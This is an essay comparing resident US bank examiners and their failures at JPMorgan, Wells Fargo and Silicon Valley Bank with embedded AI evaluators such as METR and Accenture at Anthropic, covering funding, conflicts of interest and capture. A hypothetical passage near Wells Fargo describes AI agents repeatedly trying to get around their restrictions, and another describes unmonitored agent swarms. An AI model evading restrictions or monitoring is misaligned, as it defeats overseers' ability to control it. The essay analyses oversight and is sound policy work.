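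Banks also pay for much of their own supervision. The OCC charges each national bank a fee twice a year, based mainly on the bank's assets, and gets no money from Congress. The FDIC is funded by the premiums that banks pay for deposit insurance. The Federal Reserve has its own income, mostly interest on the bonds it owns, but it charges the largest holding companies for supervision and passes the money to the Treasury.

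The fees are less of a problem than they sound, because a bank can't negotiate them or withhold them after a bad rating. But it can sometimes change regulators. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter and moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees. A Senate investigation later found that one savings bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 percent of that agency's revenue. An agency in this position has a reason to keep its largest banks happy, even though they don't pay its examiners directly. In 2010 Congress passed a law abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision, which closed the following year.

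### Shares, loans and later jobs

OCC employees, their spouses and their young children generally may not own shares in any commercial bank or its parent company. The ban covers all banks because examiners move between them, and because news about one bank can change the price of another's shares.

Federal law also makes it a crime for examiners to accept a loan or gift from a bank they examine. The penalty is up to a year in prison, and the examiner loses the job. Since 2003 Congress has allowed credit cards and mortgages on an examiner's main home, if the bank offers the same terms it would offer anyone else. Before then, an examiner assigned to a few very large banks could have had trouble finding a lender.

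The OCC normally moves an examiner-in-charge to another bank after about five years. The new examiner has to learn the bank almost from the beginning but has no past decisions there to defend.

Senior examiners who leave the government must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they examined or its parent company, whether as an employee, director or consultant (12 U.S.C. § 1820(k)). Congress passed the rule in 2004, after the official who had led the OCC's examinations of Riggs Bank went to work there. An examiner who breaks the rule faces a ban from banking of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000 before adjustment for inflation, or both.

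The rule applies only to people who had continuing, broad responsibility for examining a particular bank for at least two of their last twelve months in government. Someone who leads the team at Bank A until June 30 can't join Bank A until the following summer but could start at Bank B on July 1. A junior member of the same team could go straight to Bank A. The Federal Reserve extended its version to more senior staff in 2016, after a former New York Fed examiner brought confidential documents to Goldman Sachs, embarrassing both institutions. The waiting period had not kept him out of Goldman because he had been responsible for a different bank.

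Examiners must stop working on a bank's affairs while they are negotiating for a job there. This matters because an examiner who hopes for an offer has the strongest reason to be lenient before leaving the regulator.

### Evidence of capture

These rules mostly deal with money. They do much less to prevent capture, the tendency of overseers to adopt the interests or outlook of those they oversee, because examiners can come to see things as a bank does without owning its stock or wanting to work there.

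In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed staff. He reported that examiners deferred too much to banks and so pursued problems less forcefully than they should have. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." He also reported that staff feared contradicting their superiors, and that their criticism grew weaker with each attempt to reach a consensus.

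Beim asked a small sample of people to explain a disaster in hindsight, when they had reason to blame the institution. But they were insiders criticizing their own employer in a report its president had ordered. Beim recommended hiring examiners who would speak up.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and became one of its resident examiners at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations before the Fed fired her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014.

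Some of the recordings concerned a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalized by taking temporary custody of shares Santander owned. Segarra's superior called the deal "legal but shady". After the examiners met with Goldman to ask about it, one of them worried that too much criticism might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. That worry is harder to recognize as deference because it is reasonable for anyone who depends on a company's cooperation.

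Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said the Fed fired her for refusing to change this finding. The Fed denied this and said it fired her for her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right. The recordings can't settle that dispute either, but they show how examiners talked when they thought nobody outside was listening.

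Researchers have also tested whether examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used thousands of public résumés to trace moves between banks and their regulators, then compared those moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, perhaps because banks then needed people who understood the rules. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect banks to hire more of them when enforcement was weak. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster similarly found that financial companies tended to become less risky after hiring former regulators, with little sign that the regulators had done them favors beforehand.

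Résumés, however, don't show whether an examiner held back criticism. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied whether future job prospects affect the behavior of federal employees more generally. Some restrictions on later employment apply only above a certain salary, and the economists found an unusual number of salaries just below it. In agencies with a lot of power over well-paid industries, some employees apparently gave up a raise to avoid the restrictions. This shows that future jobs influence regulators' decisions about their own careers, but it doesn't show that they influence bank examinations.

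A fourth study suggests that it matters a lot who employs the examiner. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so Sumit Agarwal and colleagues could compare how two regulators rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers attributed the gap partly to state regulators' greater concern for their local economies and to differences in resources. They found no evidence that the prospect of jobs at banks explained it.

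Together these studies suggest that the simplest form of corruption, in which an examiner does a bank a favor and gets a job in return, is fairly rare. Beim and Segarra described a workplace where being difficult hurts an examiner's career, a problem that conflict-of-interest rules are less able to prevent.

### METR's money

METR takes no cash from AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on a forum that METR puts independence and trustworthiness first and had never accepted payment from a frontier developer for running an evaluation. This policy is stricter than the one in banking, where the companies being examined cover most of the cost.

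Donors, rather than the company it examines, fund METR. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of philanthropists gave about $38 million to a joint project with the research organization RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. On August 14, 2026, a month before Amodei's essay, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR could therefore still pay its staff if it lost its place at Anthropic.

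METR's supporters include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. It refuses donations of any size that employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, make or direct, a rule repeated on its *Why donate?* page.

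That rule mentions employees but not investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. These public connections are not evidence that either man has tried to influence METR's findings or still owns shares in Anthropic. But an OCC examiner could not own shares in a bank, and it's fair to ask whether an evaluator's large donors should disclose any shares they own in the companies it examines.

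METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. Using Anthropic's tokens to test an Anthropic model is a form of access, like the room a bank gives its examiners. Tokens that METR uses for its own programming are closer to a gift, because it would otherwise have to buy them.

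### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges argued in September that METR was never independent enough to be captured, because it came from the same small community as the people it would be checking. The argument relies partly on facts METR has published and partly on what Gyges infers from them.

| Subject | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties | METR disclosed "strong social ties" between some of its staff and AI company employees | These ties would disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors |
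| Shared offices | METR disclosed that it worked in a research center, Constellation, that also hosted AI company staff | Evaluators would mostly be spending time with friends, or with their superiors' friends |
| Free tokens | METR accepts them and says so | They are worth many millions of dollars and compromise METR |
| Past funding | Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the organization from which METR split | METR still depends on the same donors through intermediaries |
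| Motive | Amodei compared evaluators like METR to bank supervisors | Anthropic made the comparison to avoid real oversight |

The disclosure about social ties is the best evidence in the table, since METR had no reason to exaggerate them. It does not identify which employees have such ties, though, and METR, which has about 35 staff according to Gyges, could probably find six without close friends at Anthropic. Whether it did so matters more than how common such ties are among its staff.

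Gyges's argument about past funding is weaker. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety work. One of its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. In 2022, Coefficient Giving gave about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organization at the time. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but adds that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that everyone involved understood the money would end up at METR, but admits he "can't prove" it. Without the terms of the grant, this remains a guess. Even if he is right, a donor that wants AI companies to be safer wouldn't obviously want METR to go easy on them.

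Gyges's accusation about Anthropic's motive has the least support. Gyges argues that the arrangement is so weak that Anthropic must have intended it to be, but Anthropic might have picked METR because it was the best-known group able to start within weeks.

In the longer account of its spring report on several AI companies, METR itself wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR still stood by the report's conclusions.

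Some of that is ordinary caution, since an evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. The high bar for redactions is more troubling. It resembles the worry Segarra's colleague had about discouraging Goldman, and neither case involved a payment.

### Rules for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations that includes METR, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in these conditions. The check on employment misses people who recently worked for the company, once consulted for it or have a job offer from it. The rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

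Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd story. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and founds an evaluator. His funding comes from a charity belonging to their father, who is also the company's investor. During an evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bank examiners already have rules for much of this. An examiner considering such an offer would have to stop working on the bank, and the leader of the team couldn't take the job for a year.

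Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluation today. No conflict-of-interest rule could prevent this while the company decides whom to invite back. Banks can't decide whether their examiners return, which is probably the greatest advantage those examiners have over METR's team.

A similar objection follows from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), in which Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini classified audits of algorithms by the auditor's relationship with the company. A company's own staff conduct first-party audits, its contractors conduct second-party audits, and only people with no contractual relationship with the company conduct third-party audits. METR works under a contract with Anthropic, so it would not count as a third party under this definition, even though Anthropic pays it nothing. Applying the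 definition to METR is an inference, because the paper came out four years before METR moved into Anthropic's offices.

The drawback of their definition is that a researcher with no contract usually has no inside access either. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three other colleagues proposed a national board that would accredit auditors and help them get access, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate for it with the company they were investigating. Bank examiners get much the same benefit from working for the government.

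### Replies to the critics

Anthropic defines independence mainly to mean that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not rely on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part well by refusing cash. The operational part is harder, since studying unreleased models and private data is central to METR's work and only the companies can supply them. The definition doesn't cover friendships, although they are Gyges's most serious objection.

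METR's published policy commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it works poorly for omissions. If an evaluator with a friend at Anthropic decides not to pursue a lead, readers will see the note about the friendship but won't know what the report may be missing because of it.

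In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which dealt with its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It called that work informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements. This only partly answers Gyges's charge that METR went along with a false comparison, because Anthropic now presents METR's work as a way to hold the company to account, and METR agreed to do that work.

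The best reply to Gyges is that his standard, a ban on all social ties, would exclude many of the people best able to notice a bad argument. To judge whether a company's safety argument is sound, an evaluator has to understand how people train the newest models, and most people who understand that have worked at an AI company or have friends who do. elizabethbarnes wrote that METR hires people who might otherwise work for frontier developers, so it competes with them directly for staff. Barnes herself once worked at OpenAI.

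Bank regulators had the same difficulty and spent decades reducing it. The OCC hires many examiners early in their careers and trains them for several years before commissioning them, so an examiner can become an expert without ever working for a bank. AI evaluators have no comparable training program yet. METR's new funding could pay for one, but its trainees would finish long after the decisions that worry Amodei have been made.

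In the meantime, METR could copy the bank rules that are easier to adopt. It could keep people with close friends or relatives at Anthropic off the embedded team, rotate the team's leader, and require the leader to wait a year before working for Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) already provides for keeping staff off work where they have a conflict, although Apollo accepts market-rate payment from the companies it evaluates. A waiting period would make recruiting harder, because it would bar an evaluator from one of the field's best-paying employers for a year.

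Other critics worry about evaluators' beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Someone from that background may be more inclined to exaggerate catastrophic risks than to excuse them, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that METR will be too gentle. But many early Anthropic employees came from the same circles, and a team that shares the company's outlook could be strict about the dangers they both expect and still overlook one that neither has thought about.

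### Accenture, the paid evaluator

Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator in September, has a different problem because Anthropic will pay for its work directly, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture agreed to buy in January 2026, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

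Accenture is also an important customer and business partner of Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc points out that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, Accenture would have to explain to its clients why it had been recommending the product.

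Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the contract. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion over five years went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But Faculty is far smaller, and the managers whose careers depend on the contract may think about it differently from Accenture's shareholders.

Accenture has some reasons to be strict. A consulting firm depends on its reputation, which would suffer if the firm approved a model that later caused a disaster. Businesses that use Claude through Accenture also want to know about Claude's faults. But these incentives are strongest for faults that customers would notice, and weaker for a danger that might never appear or might appear years after the evaluators had moved on.

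METR is the more independent of the two by Anthropic's own definition. Accenture depends on Anthropic for payment on this project and for a product that Accenture sells to clients. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and said that long-term funding should come from a common pool or from governments. It is paying Accenture itself because it found no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

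### Pooled and government funding

In a pooled system, AI companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would use the money to hire and assign evaluators. A company would still pay for scrutiny, as banks do, but couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

Evidence from another industry suggests that auditors' independence can make a large difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, involving several hundred factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The remaining factories kept the old system, under which auditors often reported pollution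 just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to central payment. Repeating the measurements may have mattered just as much, and nobody can yet check an evaluator's judgment about an AI model as easily as a pollution reading from a chimney. Still, the auditors became more honest without being replaced by people with no ties to industry, which is encouraging for AI evaluation because it has so few experts.

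An AI fund would have fewer members than a bank regulator does. Suppose three developers had annual revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion, and each paid 0.1 percent. The fund would collect $100 million a year, half of it from the largest company. If membership were voluntary, that company could threaten to halve the budget by leaving, a much stronger position than Washington Mutual ever had. The fund would need a law making payment compulsory. Someone would also have to choose the people who run it, and a board of AI executives would bring back much of the problem the fund was supposed to solve.

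Direct government funding would avoid some of this, and METR already receives a little public money from Britain and the European Union. But government funding would also expose evaluators to political pressure. A government that wanted its own AI companies to beat foreign ones could cut the budget of an evaluator that kept finding reasons to slow down. Spreading the funding across several governments and a compulsory industry fund would make such pressure harder to apply, though evaluators would still have to worry about being invited back unless they had a legal right to enter the company.

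## Has stationing examiners inside banks prevented failures?

Most economists who have tested whether bank supervision makes banks safer conclude that it does, but none has isolated the effect of stationing examiners inside banks. Resident examiners have worked at banks for years while serious problems grew. The shortcomings of American supervision are best documented at JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank because official investigators later reviewed the examiners' files.

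### JPMorgan Chase and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. They were so large that other traders called the man who placed them the London Whale. The *New York Times* reported that none of the roughly 110 examiners at JPMorgan worked in the Chief Investment Office, in either New York or London.

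The New York Fed knew that the office was taking risks. Its examiners planned to review the office's trading in 2008 and its risk management in 2010, and another Fed team recommended a full examination in 2009, according to *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The New York Fed carried out none of these examinations. It was short of staff, and it lost much of its knowledge of the office when it reorganized its JPMorgan team in 2011. It also failed to discuss its concerns with the OCC, which supervised the national bank where the trading took place. The inspector general could not say whether any of the examinations would have caught the weaknesses behind the loss.

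A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the OCC had missed other warnings. In December 2010 its examiners told the Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions better. The head of the office, Ina Drew, objected strongly, and the examiners didn't check whether she had complied. In January 2012 the bank told them that it planned to shrink its derivatives portfolio, but the portfolio tripled in three months, to a net face value of about $157 billion. The bank also notified the OCC that it had broken a limit on its estimated losses and was switching to a new model, which cut the estimate for the office by about half. The examiners did not ask why the estimate had fallen so much. They learned the size of the trades from news reports in April.

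JPMorgan misled its examiners and deserves much of the blame. But the examiners had enough information to ask harder questions and worked close enough to ask them in person. They didn't look closely enough to establish that there was a problem, so they never urged the bank to fix one.

The loss did not endanger JPMorgan, which still earned $21.3 billion that year, so an examiner worried about the bank's survival could reasonably have put other subjects first. Even so, we can infer little about what examiners are watching from how many are in the building. The New York Fed's reorganization also showed a drawback of rotating staff, and losing one experienced person would hurt METR's team of six more than a team of 40.

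### Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts

Examiners at Wells Fargo heard early that employees were opening accounts customers had not requested. Employees did this because managers pressed them to sell each household an average of eight products. The OCC had a permanent team of about 60 people at the bank, according to a later Reuters report. In January 2010 the examiners questioned Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail business, in person about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were cheating to meet sales targets.

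Tolstedt replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged people to complain, and that the bank looked into each valid complaint. The OCC's 2017 review of its own work, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo*, found no evidence that the examiners investigated further or asked the bank for an analysis.

They came close to the problem several more times. Later in 2010 they checked 14 cases of various kinds from the bank's ethics hotline and were satisfied with how the bank had handled them. That September they wrote that they knew of no assessment of the eight-product goal's risks. For 2011 they planned a 66-day review of how the bank paid its ordinary employees, then replaced it with 20 days on the work of the bank's own auditors. In 2013 they took only a "high level" look at sales incentives, and recorded that they had too few people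 to fully assess the retail bank's customer protections.

In October and December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Wells Fargo employees were forging signatures and opening accounts without customers' knowledge. In January 2014 the OCC sent the bank the results of its 2013 examination and wrote that it had found nothing in the incentive program that would encourage aggressive selling.

The examiners later explained themselves to the Treasury Department's inspector general for its 2020 report, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales*. They had considered deposit accounts low-risk because such accounts don't cause banks to fail. They had set each year's plan 6 to 18 months ahead and needed senior approval to change it. Wells Fargo had a good reputation, and its executives' explanations had seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed". The bank told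 them in January 2014 that it had dismissed 30 people, which seemed trivial among about 200,000 employees. The OCC alleged in 2020 that the retail business had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales-related misconduct.

The OCC had also tried to make Wells Fargo track complaints properly. It issued a supervisory finding in March 2010, closed it in October 2013 before the bank had fully corrected the problem, and moved the remaining issues into a broader finding. The bank still hadn't finished the work in 2017. This case is a good argument against the Fed's new practice of closing findings without waiting to see whether the fix lasts.

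When examiners finally tested how Wells Fargo controlled its sales practices, they moved fairly fast. They began one examination in February 2015 and another in May, the month the City of Los Angeles sued the bank, and issued five findings in June. In September 2016 the OCC fined the bank $35 million and ordered it to repay customers, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined it $100 million. The OCC had the power it needed in 2010, but its examiners lacked a clear picture of the problem because they had accepted explanations they could have tested.

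Wells Fargo admitted in a 2020 agreement with the Justice Department that leaders of its retail business had impeded two OCC examinations in 2015 by giving the agency information that played down the problem.

METR's evaluators could easily repeat the mistake of January 2010. Suppose they notice hundreds of alerts that Anthropic's AI agents have tried to get around their restrictions, and a manager says the number is high because the monitoring is so sensitive. That could well be true, but the evaluators would have to read a sample of the alerts to find out, and they would learn little about the worrying kind from a sample of 14 drawn from all kinds of alerts.

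The OCC's new focus on material financial risks would make a case like Wells Fargo harder to pursue, because the fake accounts hurt many people without threatening the bank's solvency. An AI developer could also harm the public while its own finances stayed strong.

### Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners found many problems but did not make the bank fix them in time. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. It put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, old bonds lose value because new ones pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about a fifth of its price if investors can get 4 percent elsewhere.

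Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. By the end of the year, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. Most of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

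The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. Its team for the bank had about eight people until 2021, when it set up a new team of 20. The Fed calls this team "dedicated" because its members were responsible for that bank, but the term doesn't mean they worked on site. The case is therefore better evidence about continuous supervision than about stationing examiners inside banks.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Six of them, from November 2021, concerned liquidity. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they mentioned these only in advisory comments until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. They first downgraded the bank in August 2022, then spent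 more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have committed its directors to fixing the problems. The bank failed before they delivered it.

The examiners also underestimated some of the weaknesses. They rated the bank's liquidity as strong in May 2021 and still considered it satisfactory in August 2022, although the bank had begun failing its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of deposits. The Fed concluded that supervisors had underestimated the danger and responded too slowly to what they knew.

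Two rival explanations for the delay have led to opposite advice. One explanation is that Federal Reserve staff, as they told the reviewers, had felt pressure from about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it. If this explanation is right, the stricter standards of proof that regulators have adopted since 2025 will cause more delays.

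Other critics think examiners had spread their attention too widely, and the list of open findings partly supports this view. Of the 31 findings, 13 dealt with computer systems, data or information security, and only seven dealt with liquidity or interest rates, the two weaknesses that destroyed the bank. The 13 weren't necessarily a waste of time, because banks do need secure computers. But directors who receive dozens of demands may struggle to tell which problem could close the bank. An evaluator writing to an AI company should probably say plainly which problem matters most.

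Even a prompt agreement in 2022 might not have saved the bank, because it had already bought the bonds and could sell them only at a loss. Examiners had a much better opportunity in 2020 and 2021, while the bank was buying the bonds. But its balance sheet then looked healthy, its profits were good, and the small team watching it had the least evidence.

Nobody above the examiners corrected them. The Federal Reserve Board, which checks the work of its regional banks, rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022 and praised the team at Silicon Valley Bank for its superior ability. Tarullo thinks this kind of problem is inherent in supervision. Senior officials can't easily tell whether an examiner is judging a bank well, so they give examiners detailed procedures, which can discourage them from using the judgment that makes examination worthwhile. He argues that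 supervision is likely to fail occasionally even under officials who believe in it, and notes that oversight of the banks that failed in 2023 had been weak under both Republican and Democratic administrations.

### What economists have measured

Official reviews concentrate on bank failures. Federal law requires an inspector general to explain any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a material amount, and Federal Reserve OIG (2023) is such a review of Silicon Valley Bank. No review is required when an examiner talks a bank out of a reckless loan. If supervisors saved 90 of 100 banks that would otherwise have failed, the required reviews would cover only the ten that failed.

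Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so heavily supervised banks may fail more often than others even if supervision helps. To get around this, economists have looked for cases where banks got more or less supervision for reasons that had little to do with their riskiness.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser matched banks that ranked among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. Supervisors in each of the 12 districts pay extra attention to its largest banks. A medium-sized bank may be one of the five largest in a district with few big banks, while a nearly identical bank elsewhere ranks far lower. Using records of how supervisors spent their time, the economists confirmed that the highly ranked banks got more of it than their size and complexity would explain.

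The banks that got more attention from supervisors made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that supervisors can prevent some bad risks without stopping good business. However, a bank that is prominent in its region may be more cautious for other reasons, such as its standing with local politicians, and matching can't rule out every such difference.

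John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened when supervisors left. In 1983 the agency that oversaw savings institutions in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and 11 of the 48 people in its supervision division moved with it. For roughly two years, until it rebuilt its staff, the office examined the region's savings institutions far less often. They responded by growing faster and taking much more risk than institutions elsewhere, particularly in property lending, and they later failed more often.

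This is the strongest evidence that examiners prevent failures, since the staff quit because of the move and not because of anything the institutions had done. The region's oil and property markets collapsed later in the decade, so it is harder to say how many of the failures weak supervision caused. But the extra risk-taking came before the worst of the collapse. Savings institutions of the early 1980s were also unusually tempted to gamble, because many were close to insolvency, Congress had just freed them to enter new businesses, and deposit insurance would cover much of any loss.

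Studies from Europe give a better idea of how examiners change a bank's behavior. Andrea Passalacqua, Paolo Angelini, Francesca Lotti and Giovanni Soggia studied inspections of small Italian banks in the 2010s. The Bank of Italy chose which banks to inspect partly in a way the economists could treat as nearly random. After an inspection, banks reported more of their loans as bad. Their borrowers had not suddenly become poorer, so the banks had probably been hiding losses. The banks lent less for a while, then increased their lending as they changed their managers and lending policies.

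Diana Bonfim, Geraldo Cerqueiro, Hans Degryse and Steven Ongena studied loans to Portuguese "zombie" firms, which can survive only if a bank keeps lending them money to repay their old debts. A bank may do this to avoid reporting a loss. Between 2011 and 2014, during Portugal's financial crisis, the central bank sent teams to inspect large banks' loans. Afterward, an inspected bank was about 20 percent less likely to refinance a zombie firm, and more of those firms defaulted. The inspections had this effect even though the banks already had to send the central bank detailed data about their loans, which supports Anthropic's claim that outsiders can learn things on the premises that they would not learn from a company's reports.

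### Do examiners need to stay?

The Italian and Portuguese inspectors visited for a limited time. If a bank changes its habits after a visit, it may not need inspectors there all year. Euro area supervisors already rely on such visits.

More frequent examinations appear to help small banks. Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu compared similar American banks just above and just below the size limit under which a bank may go longer between examinations. They found that the banks above the limit, which face more frequent examinations, lost less on their loans and earned higher profits. This is a reason to worry about moving more small banks to an 18-month cycle, as regulators did in 2026, but it is weak evidence about banks that already have examiners on site every week.

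Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela came closer to testing the effect of physical presence. When the OCC closed some of its field offices, the banks they had supervised paid out more cash to shareholders, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. Being near a bank apparently helped examiners supervise it. But these examiners worked from nearby offices rather than inside the banks, and when an office closed, its banks may also have lost examiners who had known them for years.

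Regulators have never created the conditions for a good test at the largest banks. After 2013, the OCC planned to move resident examiners out of some banks before others, which would have let economists compare the banks, but it never did so on the planned scale. During the pandemic, examiners at all the large banks went home at about the same time, leaving no bank with a normal resident team for comparison. The pandemic also changed the economy so much that researchers couldn't easily separate its effects from those of remote examination.

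A fair test might randomly assign some large banks a resident team and others the same number of examiners working from a regional office. Regulators would be reluctant to risk this with a bank like JPMorgan, and there are too few banks of that size for a reliable result. So the case for resident examiners at the largest banks rests mainly on the sensible but unproven idea that examiners will learn more if they see managers every day.

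### A warning and a response

In all of these studies, the overseer could do more than investigate and publish. The Portuguese central bank could make a bank set aside money against a bad loan, and American examiners worked for agencies that could issue orders. The banks may have behaved better because examiners understood them, because they feared a penalty, or both. Economists haven't separated these effects, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would remain if the overseer, like METR, lacked such powers.

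In one respect, METR could do better than the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank, who had to win the agreement of colleagues in San Francisco and Washington before taking a strong step. The Fed concluded that this search for consensus slowed them down. METR doesn't need an agency's approval to tell Anthropic's chief executive that a safeguard is failing. It can also publish its conclusion, subject to redactions, without proving its case to a judge.

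But Anthropic would then have to act on METR's warning, and Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within a year. The Fed spent more than seven months drafting one informal agreement with a bank, even though it had the legal power to give the bank orders. If METR took that long to reach a conclusion and Anthropic took several more months to respond, the swarm could appear before Anthropic acted, even if the warning was accurate.

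Anthropic could prepare for this by agreeing in advance how it would respond to particular findings. For instance, it could promise to suspend any group of AI agents within a day if METR showed that nobody was monitoring them. The evaluators would know what evidence they needed, and managers would have less room to argue about the consequences after hearing bad news. Banks already work this way when their capital falls too low. Someone also has to check that the measurement behind such a rule is accurate. In the London Whale case, JPMorgan's new model made its trades look safer without reducing their risk.

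### The costs of continuous supervision

Continuous supervision takes money and staff time. The OCC alone spends more than $1 billion a year, and banks employ many people to prepare for examinations and respond to findings. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reported in 2024, from a survey of its members, that employees' hours spent on compliance and examiners' demands had grown by 61 percent between 2016 and 2023. That figure deserves some caution because the institute's members want lighter supervision, and it includes work that a prudent bank would do anyway.

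Too much caution could do more harm than the expense of examiners' salaries. Tarullo notes that a bank could avoid all risk only by buying the safest government bonds, and would then make no loans to households or businesses. He also thinks that examiners following standard procedures can burden a bank with pointless demands while overlooking its real dangers. An AI evaluator could do similar harm by insisting on excessive testing of a useful medical model whose risks were already low.

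Strict supervision does not always reduce lending, however. João Granja and Christian Leuz found that savings institutions that got tougher supervisors after Congress abolished the lenient Office of Thrift Supervision increased their lending to small businesses by about 10 percent. The economists attributed part of the increase to better management, which fits the Italian evidence that inspected banks eventually lent more. Hirtle and her colleagues also found no loss of growth or profit. An overseer who makes a company face its mistakes may therefore help its business.

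Some critics object that detailed oversight favors large firms, because they can spread its fixed costs over more business. Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely analyzed a 2015 survey in which the smallest American community banks, with less than $100 million in assets, spent about 8.7 percent of their noninterest expenses on compliance, while those with between $1 billion and $10 billion spent about 2.9 percent. Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend found a similar pattern in the Federal Reserve's work, where supervisors spend more hours on bigger banks, but the hours rise more slowly than the banks' assets.

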